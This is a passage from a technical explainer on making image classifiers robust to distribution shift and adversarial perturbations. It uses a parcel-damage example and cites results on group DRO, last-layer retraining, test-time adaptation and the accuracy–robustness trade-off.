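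Other recent work has similar limits. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) proposes a method that compares a detector's predictions with the mix of classes in its training data. The method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted mix, and most of its errors were below 10 points. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation commonly assumes the right label for a given input stays the same. Estimates that rely on this assumption can't account for concept shift, such as a warehouse that counts scuffed tape as damage.

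Finding individual mistakes is a different task from estimating how many there are. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) addresses errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. Its method, CANARY, combines confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. On the paper's main measure, CANARY ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. The gain can be tiny, at 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUC for two versions of one network. The parcel company could use such a ranking to choose which boxes a person should check, but the ranking wouldn't show whether accuracy had stayed within the limit.

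A few labels can correct a label-free estimate. In prediction-powered inference, which *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends to measures such as AUC under covariate shift, the tester adds the average error found on labelled cases to an estimate from many unlabelled ones. For accuracy, with $q(x)$ as the classifier's confidence, $N$ unlabelled photographs and $n$ labelled ones, a basic version is

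$$\hat A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q(x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\mathrm{correct}_i-q(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $\mathrm{correct}_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose average confidence is 93% on 10,000 unlabelled photographs and also on 300 labelled ones, but the classifier gets only 87% of the labelled ones right. The estimate is then 87%. With the labels alone, its standard error would be 1.9 points. If confidence explains 30% of the variation in which answers are right, the unlabelled photographs can reduce that to about 1.6. The 300 labelled parcels have to be a random sample from the second warehouse, since a correction measured on unusually easy parcels would leave the estimate too high.

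## Choosing a remedy

The company's tests could show that the classifier relies on the mat, or that it handles the mat well but loses accuracy with camera B. The remedy for one fault does little to fix the other. Balancing the mats adds no photographs from camera B, and adding photographs from camera B with the old pattern of mats would teach the network the same shortcut on a new camera. The choice of remedy also depends on which labels and photographs the company has or can get.

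### Balancing the groups

If the company knows which training photographs show a mat, it can make the four combinations of mat and damage count equally. It can either discard photographs until each combination has 200, leaving 800 of the 4,000, or keep them all and give each of the 400 exceptions nine times the weight. Weighting can fail with large networks because they can memorise the exceptions, as happened with the blond men in CelebA, so discarding may work better even though it wastes data.

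Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Suppose the average loss is 0.05 in both majority groups, 0.9 for damaged parcels without a mat and 0.8 for undamaged parcels with one. The overall average is only 0.13, so ordinary training has little left to gain, but group DRO works on the 0.9. It needs a group label for every training photograph. Memorisation can defeat it too, so developers stop training early or penalise large weights.

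### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns the features from the earlier layers into a class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight in that layer. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested them with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones:

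| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any counterexamples could recognise the birds once the background was removed. All these networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have learned some of this ability beforehand. The paper reports similar results on other datasets without pre-training.

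The remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a new one, fitted to a small set with equal numbers from every group. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features and $W$ the new layer's weights, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(W\phi(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, which matters because the balanced set can have fewer images than the network has features. Kirichenko and colleagues kept every image from the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others. They did this ten times and averaged the resulting weights.

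These are the worst-group accuracies they report. Just Train Twice is a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier network got wrong.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation images | 89.1% | 85.6% |
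| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, to train and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO with far fewer group labels, though group DRO was 3 points ahead on a task about pairs of sentences.

The parcel company could make a balanced set in a day or so by photographing 100 damaged and 100 undamaged parcels, each with and without a mat. These should be new parcels, because retraining the layer on images the network had already trained on worked considerably worse.

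The group balance of the held-out images matters more than the retraining itself. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but that worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the balance was better. So the company would gain nothing by holding back 1,000 of the first warehouse's photographs if 90% of them still followed the mat. The experiments didn't support the researchers' first explanation, that held-out images helped because their features were less tightly clustered by class than those of the training images.

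#### When the last layer isn't enough

Retraining the last layer can't recover a core feature that the earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment in which networks saw handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks and relied only on the digit. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer couldn't recover the vehicle well. When 1% of the images were exceptions, it did almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. When easier images, such as coats and dresses, replaced the vehicles, recovery worked well even without exceptions. A network can therefore encode a feature without using it in its answers, which qualifies the earlier finding about simplicity bias.

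In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Some changes require retraining the whole network. Kirichenko's team retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with their texture replaced, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those images raised shape bias to 81.4%. But retraining only the last layer takes just minutes on one graphics processor once the features have been computed, so it makes sense to try that first and check whether worst-group accuracy recovers.

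### Working without group labels

Several methods use the classifier's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer on held-out images with weights

$$\omega_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the original classifier gave to the right class, $\beta_{y_i}$ evens out the classes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma=4$, a parcel whose correct class got a probability of 20% has about 20 times the weight of one that got 95%. Parcels that contradict the mat tend to get low probabilities, so the weights partly balance the groups, which is how Hill and colleagues explain the method's success. Photographs with a wrong label get low probabilities too, so the company should check its labels first.

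Virtually all of these methods still use group-labelled data to choose their settings, as Kirichenko's team points out. In their work on generative classifiers, Li and colleagues instead chose all settings by accuracy on validation data without group labels. They also trained every network from scratch, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. In their tests, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 32.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training, and did worse than ordinary training on CelebA (42.1% against 50.5%).

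#### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is given each class, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to an image, had the network remove it once for each possible class, and repeated this with different noise. They then chose the class for which the network removed the noise most accurately. A generative classifier can't reduce its training loss much by learning the mat alone, because it also has to account for the cardboard.

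| Test | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

None of these methods used group labels, even to choose settings. Two checks support the explanation. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's size probably wasn't the cause. For the comments, training an ordinary classifier to also model the text, without conditioning on the class, left worst-group accuracy at about 35%.

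The gain over class balancing on CelebA is tiny, however, and the advantage can reverse when the core feature varies a lot, as it did on the team's artificial data. Li and colleagues also say that these classifiers take an impractical amount of computation to run. The amount grows with the number of classes, so it would be lower for parcels than for ImageNet. If each parcel needed 100 noisy copies, each tested against two classes, 10,000 parcels a day would take two million passes through the network, or about 23 a second around the clock. Labelling a few hundred photographs for the mat takes little effort by comparison, so generative classifiers seem most useful when nobody can name the spurious feature.

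### When the physical change is known

If accuracy falls with camera B or in dim light, the most direct remedy is to add labelled photographs taken under those conditions. Even a small number can help, as one slide from Camelyon17's test hospital and ten photographs per class from a second phone did in the earlier experiments. Every class has to appear under every condition, or the classifier can learn a new shortcut by predicting the class from the camera.

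Where collecting enough photographs is impractical, a developer can simulate the change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call a function $G(x,\delta)$ a model of natural variation if it changes an image $x$ in a realistic way and $\delta$ controls how. They train the classifier on the hardest version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell_\theta\bigl(G(x,\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

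Training against worst-case pixel changes is the special case $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$. For some other changes, such as rotation, $G$ is already known and $\delta$ is just the angle. Nobody can write down a formula that adds snow to a street scene, so Robey and colleagues trained a generative network to do it, using unlabelled images with and without snow. Different values of $\delta$ then produce anything from light to heavy snow.

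They tried three ways to use $G$. The first searches step by step for the $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, the second tries several at random and keeps the worst, and the third, which is the simplest, trains on random versions without looking for the worst. If three simulated light levels give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 on a parcel, the second method would train on the version with a loss of 1.1.

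On some subsets of ImageNet-C, the approach improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the baselines. The comparison with ordinary training is uneven, because a learned $G$ contains information about the new condition that ordinary training lacks. The paper also reports better results than established methods that use the same kind of unlabelled images, which is a fairer comparison. A model learned on one dataset could improve robustness on another, and developers could combine models of two changes. The parcel company could model the effects of dim light and camera B separately, then train on the two combined, though it would need real photographs to check the combination.

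*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) extends the idea to places not seen in training, such as the fifth hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset. The model learns how images differ between the training hospitals, so it needs no images from the new one. This can help only if the new hospital differs from the others in similar ways.

All of these methods depend on how realistic $G$ is. The earlier results with simulated recaptures suggest that a good simulator can replace much of the extra training data. But if $G$ smooths away small tears when it darkens a photograph, the classifier will learn to label blank cardboard as damaged.

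### When nobody knows what will change

A developer who can't name the change can only make training more varied. The quickest way is augmentation, which alters training images at random and keeps their labels. AugMix applies several short chains of edits $c_k$, such as rotations and shears, and blends the results with each other and with the original:

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x)$$

The weights are random, and the $w_k$ sum to 1. An extra loss term penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original and two such blends. Augmentation fails when an edit removes the feature that defines the class, as strong blur could remove a small tear. It also doesn't reliably remove a shortcut. Random colour changes would make the mat's blue less informative, but the network could still rely on its outline.

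Pre-training gives the network a broader starting point by training it first on a large, varied collection. Jeon and colleagues compared both approaches with specialised methods, using ResNet-18 networks and 168 pairs of training and test data. Their controlled datasets had spurious correlations, rare conditions and unseen conditions, alone and in combination. Their real datasets were wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. Invariant risk minimisation, in the last row, looks for features that predict the label in the same way across the training data's different environments. Average accuracies were:

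| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, from scratch | Real, pre-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AugMix | 69.0% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Pre-training on ImageNet improved every method in both settings. Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation gives the best overall results, but without pre-training, none of the four kinds they tried beat ordinary training on the real datasets. Architecture also mattered on those datasets, where a pre-trained vision transformer with ordinary training reached 70.9%, slightly more than AutoAugment on the smaller ResNet-18.

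Using a large pre-trained model without further training is less dependable. The larger of two CLIP models scored 97.6% on a task with celebrity faces but 50.0% on the tissue slides, which is no better than guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

#### Why image-text pre-training helps

CLIP and similar image-text models keep much more of their accuracy on ImageNet's natural variants than ordinary classifiers do. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested possible causes separately. Models they trained on ImageNet's own photographs with captions had effective robustness no higher than that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the diversity of the web images was the main cause, and that the captions and the training method contributed little.

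The benefit of diverse training data does not come mainly from images that closely resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024) by removing images from LAION-400M until the closest remaining matches to the test images were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but kept most of their overall performance.

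In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed entire styles from the training data instead. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the paper concludes that a significant part of CLIP's apparent generalisation comes from having seen the test styles in training. The two results are consistent if a model needs training images of roughly the right kind but not near-copies of the test images. For the company, web pre-training data probably covers many cameras and light levels but is much less likely to include many dented parcels photographed from above a conveyor belt.

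### Adapting the classifier during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier with the unlabelled images it meets in use. One common method recalculates the averages that the network uses to standardise its features. Another changes some of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions,

$$H(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)$$

which is low when the network is confident. This can work because confident predictions are more often right, but it also makes a network more confident in its mistakes. If the parcel classifier relies on the mat, lowering entropy would strengthen that reliance.

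Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested more than 20 such methods on one CLIP model. The best method differed for each kind of shift:

| Method | What it adjusts | Natural variants of ImageNet | Specialised subjects | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | An offset for each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
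| OnZeta | A running estimate of how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | The layers that standardise features | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Specialised subjects include flowers and aircraft models. Two methods lowered accuracy on the corrupted images to below 5%. Methods that update parameters got most of their gain from more and better evidence, such as many cropped or altered views of an image, rather than from stronger updates. One method improved from 52.0% to 56.1% with 20 update steps per image instead of one, but took about 15 times as long.

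Updates can also build on earlier mistakes. The same method normally resets the model after every image. When Huang and colleagues turned the resets off, accuracy was good on the first 500 images, fell below 10% within 2,000, and ended at about 3%.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects results from many papers and reports both large gains and similar failures. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, adaptation cut a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 54.8% at best. On a smaller set of corrupted images, TENT, a method that lowers entropy, cut the error from 43.5% to 20.7%. After ten rounds of the same corruptions without a reset, however, its error could exceed 50%, worse than with no adaptation. TENT and another method also did worse than no adaptation on night, fog, rain and snow scenes, because they adjust a type of layer that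 the network in that test lacked.

The standard test somewhat overstates how well these methods work. Maharana and colleagues point out that it uses a fixed order of corruptions and, in some cases, large batches of well-mixed images. But a lorry might bring 200 intact boxes in a row, and a method that recalculates averages from them could correct for the lack of damage as if the camera had changed. The company's robustness requirement also assumes a fixed classifier. If the classifier keeps changing, passing the test in March is weak evidence that it would pass in April. Adaptation therefore makes more sense for changes that come too quickly or too often for the company to collect labelled photographs.

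### Comparisons with equal tuning

A new method often looks better than ordinary training because its developers spent more effort tuning it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark (2021) to compare methods fairly. In Jeon and colleagues' summary of the results, carefully tuned ordinary training did better than methods designed to generalise to new domains. Wiles and colleagues (2022) found that pre-training and augmentation helped in many cases, but that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. In their own study, Jeon and colleagues also found that most specialised methods bring limited gains, and that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others.

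The three studies are a good reason to start with a well-tuned ordinary classifier. They provide less evidence about remedies that use extra information about a known fault, such as retraining the last layer with labels for the mat.

#### Choosing settings on the test data

Even if developers tune every remedy equally, choosing settings by their scores on the shifted test set inflates the best score, partly through luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 85% in the second warehouse, and the company tests each on a different set of 400 photographs. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the best of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner would appear to have an accuracy of about 88.3%. Using the same 400 photographs for every setting would reduce this error but not remove it.

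A larger test set reduces the luck, but scores also vary between training runs. Identically trained tumour classifiers averaged 70.3% accuracy at Camelyon17's fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten would score about 80%. That classifier would be better at the fifth hospital, but the developer could find it only by using labels from there. Its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do at a sixth hospital, and no evidence that the training method is better.

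This kind of selection can be easy to miss. Jeon and colleagues tried three prompts with several multimodal models and reported the best result on each dataset. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one set of simple shapes ranged from 49.0% to 86.4% depending on the prompt, so a user who had to pick a prompt in advance could have done far worse than the published score.

Validation images from the test setting have a similar effect. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used MetaShift, in which the training images show cats and dogs on or near furniture and bicycles, while all the validation and test images show them with shelves. Last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, and their own method, which alters the features of training images to suit the hardest validation images, reached 77.2%. These scores measure how well each method uses 81 labelled images from the new setting, so they aren't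 evidence about a setting with no labels. Having so few images also helps to explain why last-layer retraining did worse here than on larger datasets.

The parcel company can use labelled photographs from the second warehouse to choose its settings, since that is where the classifier will work. It should set aside photographs of other parcels, taken on other days, and test the final classifier on them once. A developer who sells to any warehouse needs one group of warehouses for choosing settings and another for the final test.

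### From finding to first remedy

| Finding | First remedy | Re-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier follows the mat, and the company can photograph all four groups | Retrain the last layer on a balanced set of new parcels | Worst-group accuracy on other parcels, with mats added and removed |
| Worst-group accuracy stays low after that | Add more kinds of damage and counterexamples, then retrain the whole network on balanced groups | The same test, plus accuracy with the mat hidden |
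| Groups differ, but nobody can name the spurious feature | Check the labels, then give more weight to the classifier's mistakes; try a generative classifier if the cost allows | Accuracy at a warehouse that supplied no training or tuning data |
| Accuracy falls with a known camera or light level | Add labelled photographs of every class under that condition, and simulate more if they are too few | Real photographs of the same parcels under every required condition |
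| Accuracy falls at new sites for unknown reasons | Start from a broadly pre-trained network and add augmentation | Several sites kept out of both training and tuning |
| Conditions change faster than anyone can label photographs | Adapt during use, with regular resets | A long run of parcels in their real order, compared with the unadapted classifier |
| The second warehouse defines damage differently | Agree on a definition and relabel | Photographs with the new labels |

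## Whether robustness costs ordinary accuracy

Making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy under the original conditions. In the earlier calculation, where the cardboard reading is 85% accurate, ignoring the mat lowers accuracy in the first warehouse by 5 points. The company should accept that loss, because a classifier that follows the mat does no better than guessing when mats are placed at random. Researchers disagree about how often such a loss is unavoidable, partly because they use "robust" for different properties.

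### Similar losses on similar examples

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define robustness in a way that makes it go together with generalisation. They divide all possible examples, each a photograph with its label, into $K$ cells that don't depend on the training data. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if the loss on any example is within $\epsilon$ of the loss on every training example in the same cell. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution and the loss is between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

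$$|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}|\;\le\;\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The $\epsilon$ term accounts for differences within cells, while the square-root term allows for the chance that the training set has too many examples from some cells and too few from others.

With 100 cells, the parcel company's 4,000 photographs, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.19. With 10,000 cells it is above 1, so the bound is useless. Images need a lot of cells. Sorting photographs by whether each of just 20 pixels is light or dark creates over a million cells, and reducing the second term to 0.1 would then take about 145 million photographs.

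A small generalisation gap also doesn't mean high accuracy. If a program calls every parcel undamaged, its loss depends only on the label, so two cells are enough and $\epsilon$ is zero. If half the training parcels are damaged, its training error is 50%, and the theorem guarantees that its error on new parcels will be within about 5 percentage points of that.

The theorem doesn't cover distribution shift, because the proof needs the training examples to fill the cells in roughly the same proportions as the new ones. Repeating the proof for a second warehouse adds the term

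$$M\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\mu_i-\nu_i|$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the probabilities of cell $i$ in the two warehouses. Suppose the cells are the four combinations of mat and damage. Their probabilities are 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% in the first warehouse, and 25% each where the mat is random. The extra term is then 0.8, and more photographs from the first warehouse can't reduce it.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

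The best-known argument for a conflict concerns robustness to the worst bounded change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it learns from. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each have only a slight connection with it:

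$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class while barely changing the strong feature.

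Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The main step is to see what an attacked example looks like. If its strong feature was right, the attack makes it look like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary examples make up a share $1-p$ of the data, so the classifier can get at most $\delta/(1-p)$ of them wrong. It has to trust the weak features on the rest, and that makes it wrong on the attacked examples that look the same. (Counting the attacked examples whose strong feature was wrong doesn't raise the limit.)

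With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 1% ordinary error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 4% error has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so its ordinary accuracy is nearly 5 points lower than it could be. The weak features are non-robust features like those that Ilyas and colleagues trained networks to use.

The usual way to make a network give up such features is adversarial training. It minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

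$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

Before each parameter update, an attack changes the images in several small steps. Each step goes in the direction that raises the loss, and every change stays within the limit. The network then learns from the changed images. With the common choice of ten steps, an update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

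### Whether real images have the same conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict in real image classification. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. In all four datasets they checked, the separation was at least three times the attack limit, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

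If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and robust. An image changed by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but nobody can train this one directly, because it needs every possible image of each class, not just those in the dataset.

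The measured distances are weaker evidence than they look, because random examples in high dimensions are far apart even when their classes overlap. In Tsipras's task with the numbers above, accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Yet among 10,000 examples from it, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the attack limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the collected images, not the whole distribution. People usually recognise the altered images, which is a better reason to think that an accurate and robust classifier exists.

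Whatever is possible in principle, adversarial training did cost accuracy in three of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Attack limit | Ordinary training: unaltered / attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered / attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.2% / 59.8% | 99.3% / 97.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 95.9% / 2.7% | 91.7% / 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 43.5% |
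| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 90.3% / 82.3% |

Overfitting caused part of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its unaltered training images correctly, 16 points more than on the test images. With ordinary training, the gap was 6 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. With dropout, one robust method reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered SVHN images, 1.5 points below ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust method was still 7.4 points behind.

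#### When correct extra examples do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how adversarial training can reduce accuracy even if a perfect robust classifier exists and every altered image has the right label. Suppose the right answer always equals feature 1, and feature 2 is irrelevant. If the training data contain no information about either feature, training that favours small weights gives both a weight of 0. Now add one example in which both features are 1 and the answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, so the model now uses the irrelevant feature, which can make its predictions on other examples less accurate.

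If feature 1 has a variance of 1 and feature 2 a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25\times1+0.25\times10=2.75$. The extra example was correct, but it led the model to use an irrelevant feature that varies a lot. A further example with feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0 and an answer of 1 would determine both weights and reduce the error to zero. In this account, the model loses accuracy because it has too little data.

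The remedy they studied, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

For a simple linear model, they prove that this removes the cost completely. On CIFAR-10 it removed part of it:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
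| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the same unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images helped ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The loss in ordinary accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

The two teams found different effects from adding labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. These findings can both be right, because a theoretical result by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan's paper discusses, shows that the drop can first grow and then shrink to zero as data is added.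 That result applies when the permitted changes to the input are small. If they are large enough to alter the right answer, robust classifiers still lose some ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data.

### How much more data robustness takes

A dataset can be large enough for ordinary accuracy and still much too small for worst-case robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two classes that form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. They set the clouds' spread so that a single training example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. For robustness to changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, the number of examples $n$ has to satisfy, for some constants $c$ and $c'$,

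$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing on attacked examples. At the upper limit, averaging the training examples works. The number of training examples required grows with $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier trained on few examples has a small error in every coordinate, and an attacker can make these errors add up, as with the linear classifier described earlier.

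How much extra data robustness needs depends on the kind of image. If every pixel is either black or white, rounding each value undoes any small change, and one example is enough for robustness as well as for ordinary accuracy. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This probably helps to explain why robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy on MNIST in the table of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt's team had a network that correctly classified almost all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images.

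These results are consistent with Yang's existence proof. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn. It argues that learning a robust one still takes more data.

#### Generated images and the 2026 leaderboard

Since labelled photographs are expensive, developers have turned to image generators. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. On its main CIFAR-10 test, every pixel can change by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. These RobustBench entries show the effect of extra images:

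| Entry | Extra training images | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 entry was still first in April 2026. On unaltered images, it is 1.1 points behind the ordinary network in the table, but that network is much smaller and had no extra images, so the gap understates the loss of accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and still found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on unaltered images. Two entries reach 95.2% on unaltered images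 by combining a robust network with another network, but they get 68–70% on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader gets 75.2% on unaltered images and 42.7% on attacked ones.

The 2024 entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfectly realistic images, becomes

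$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

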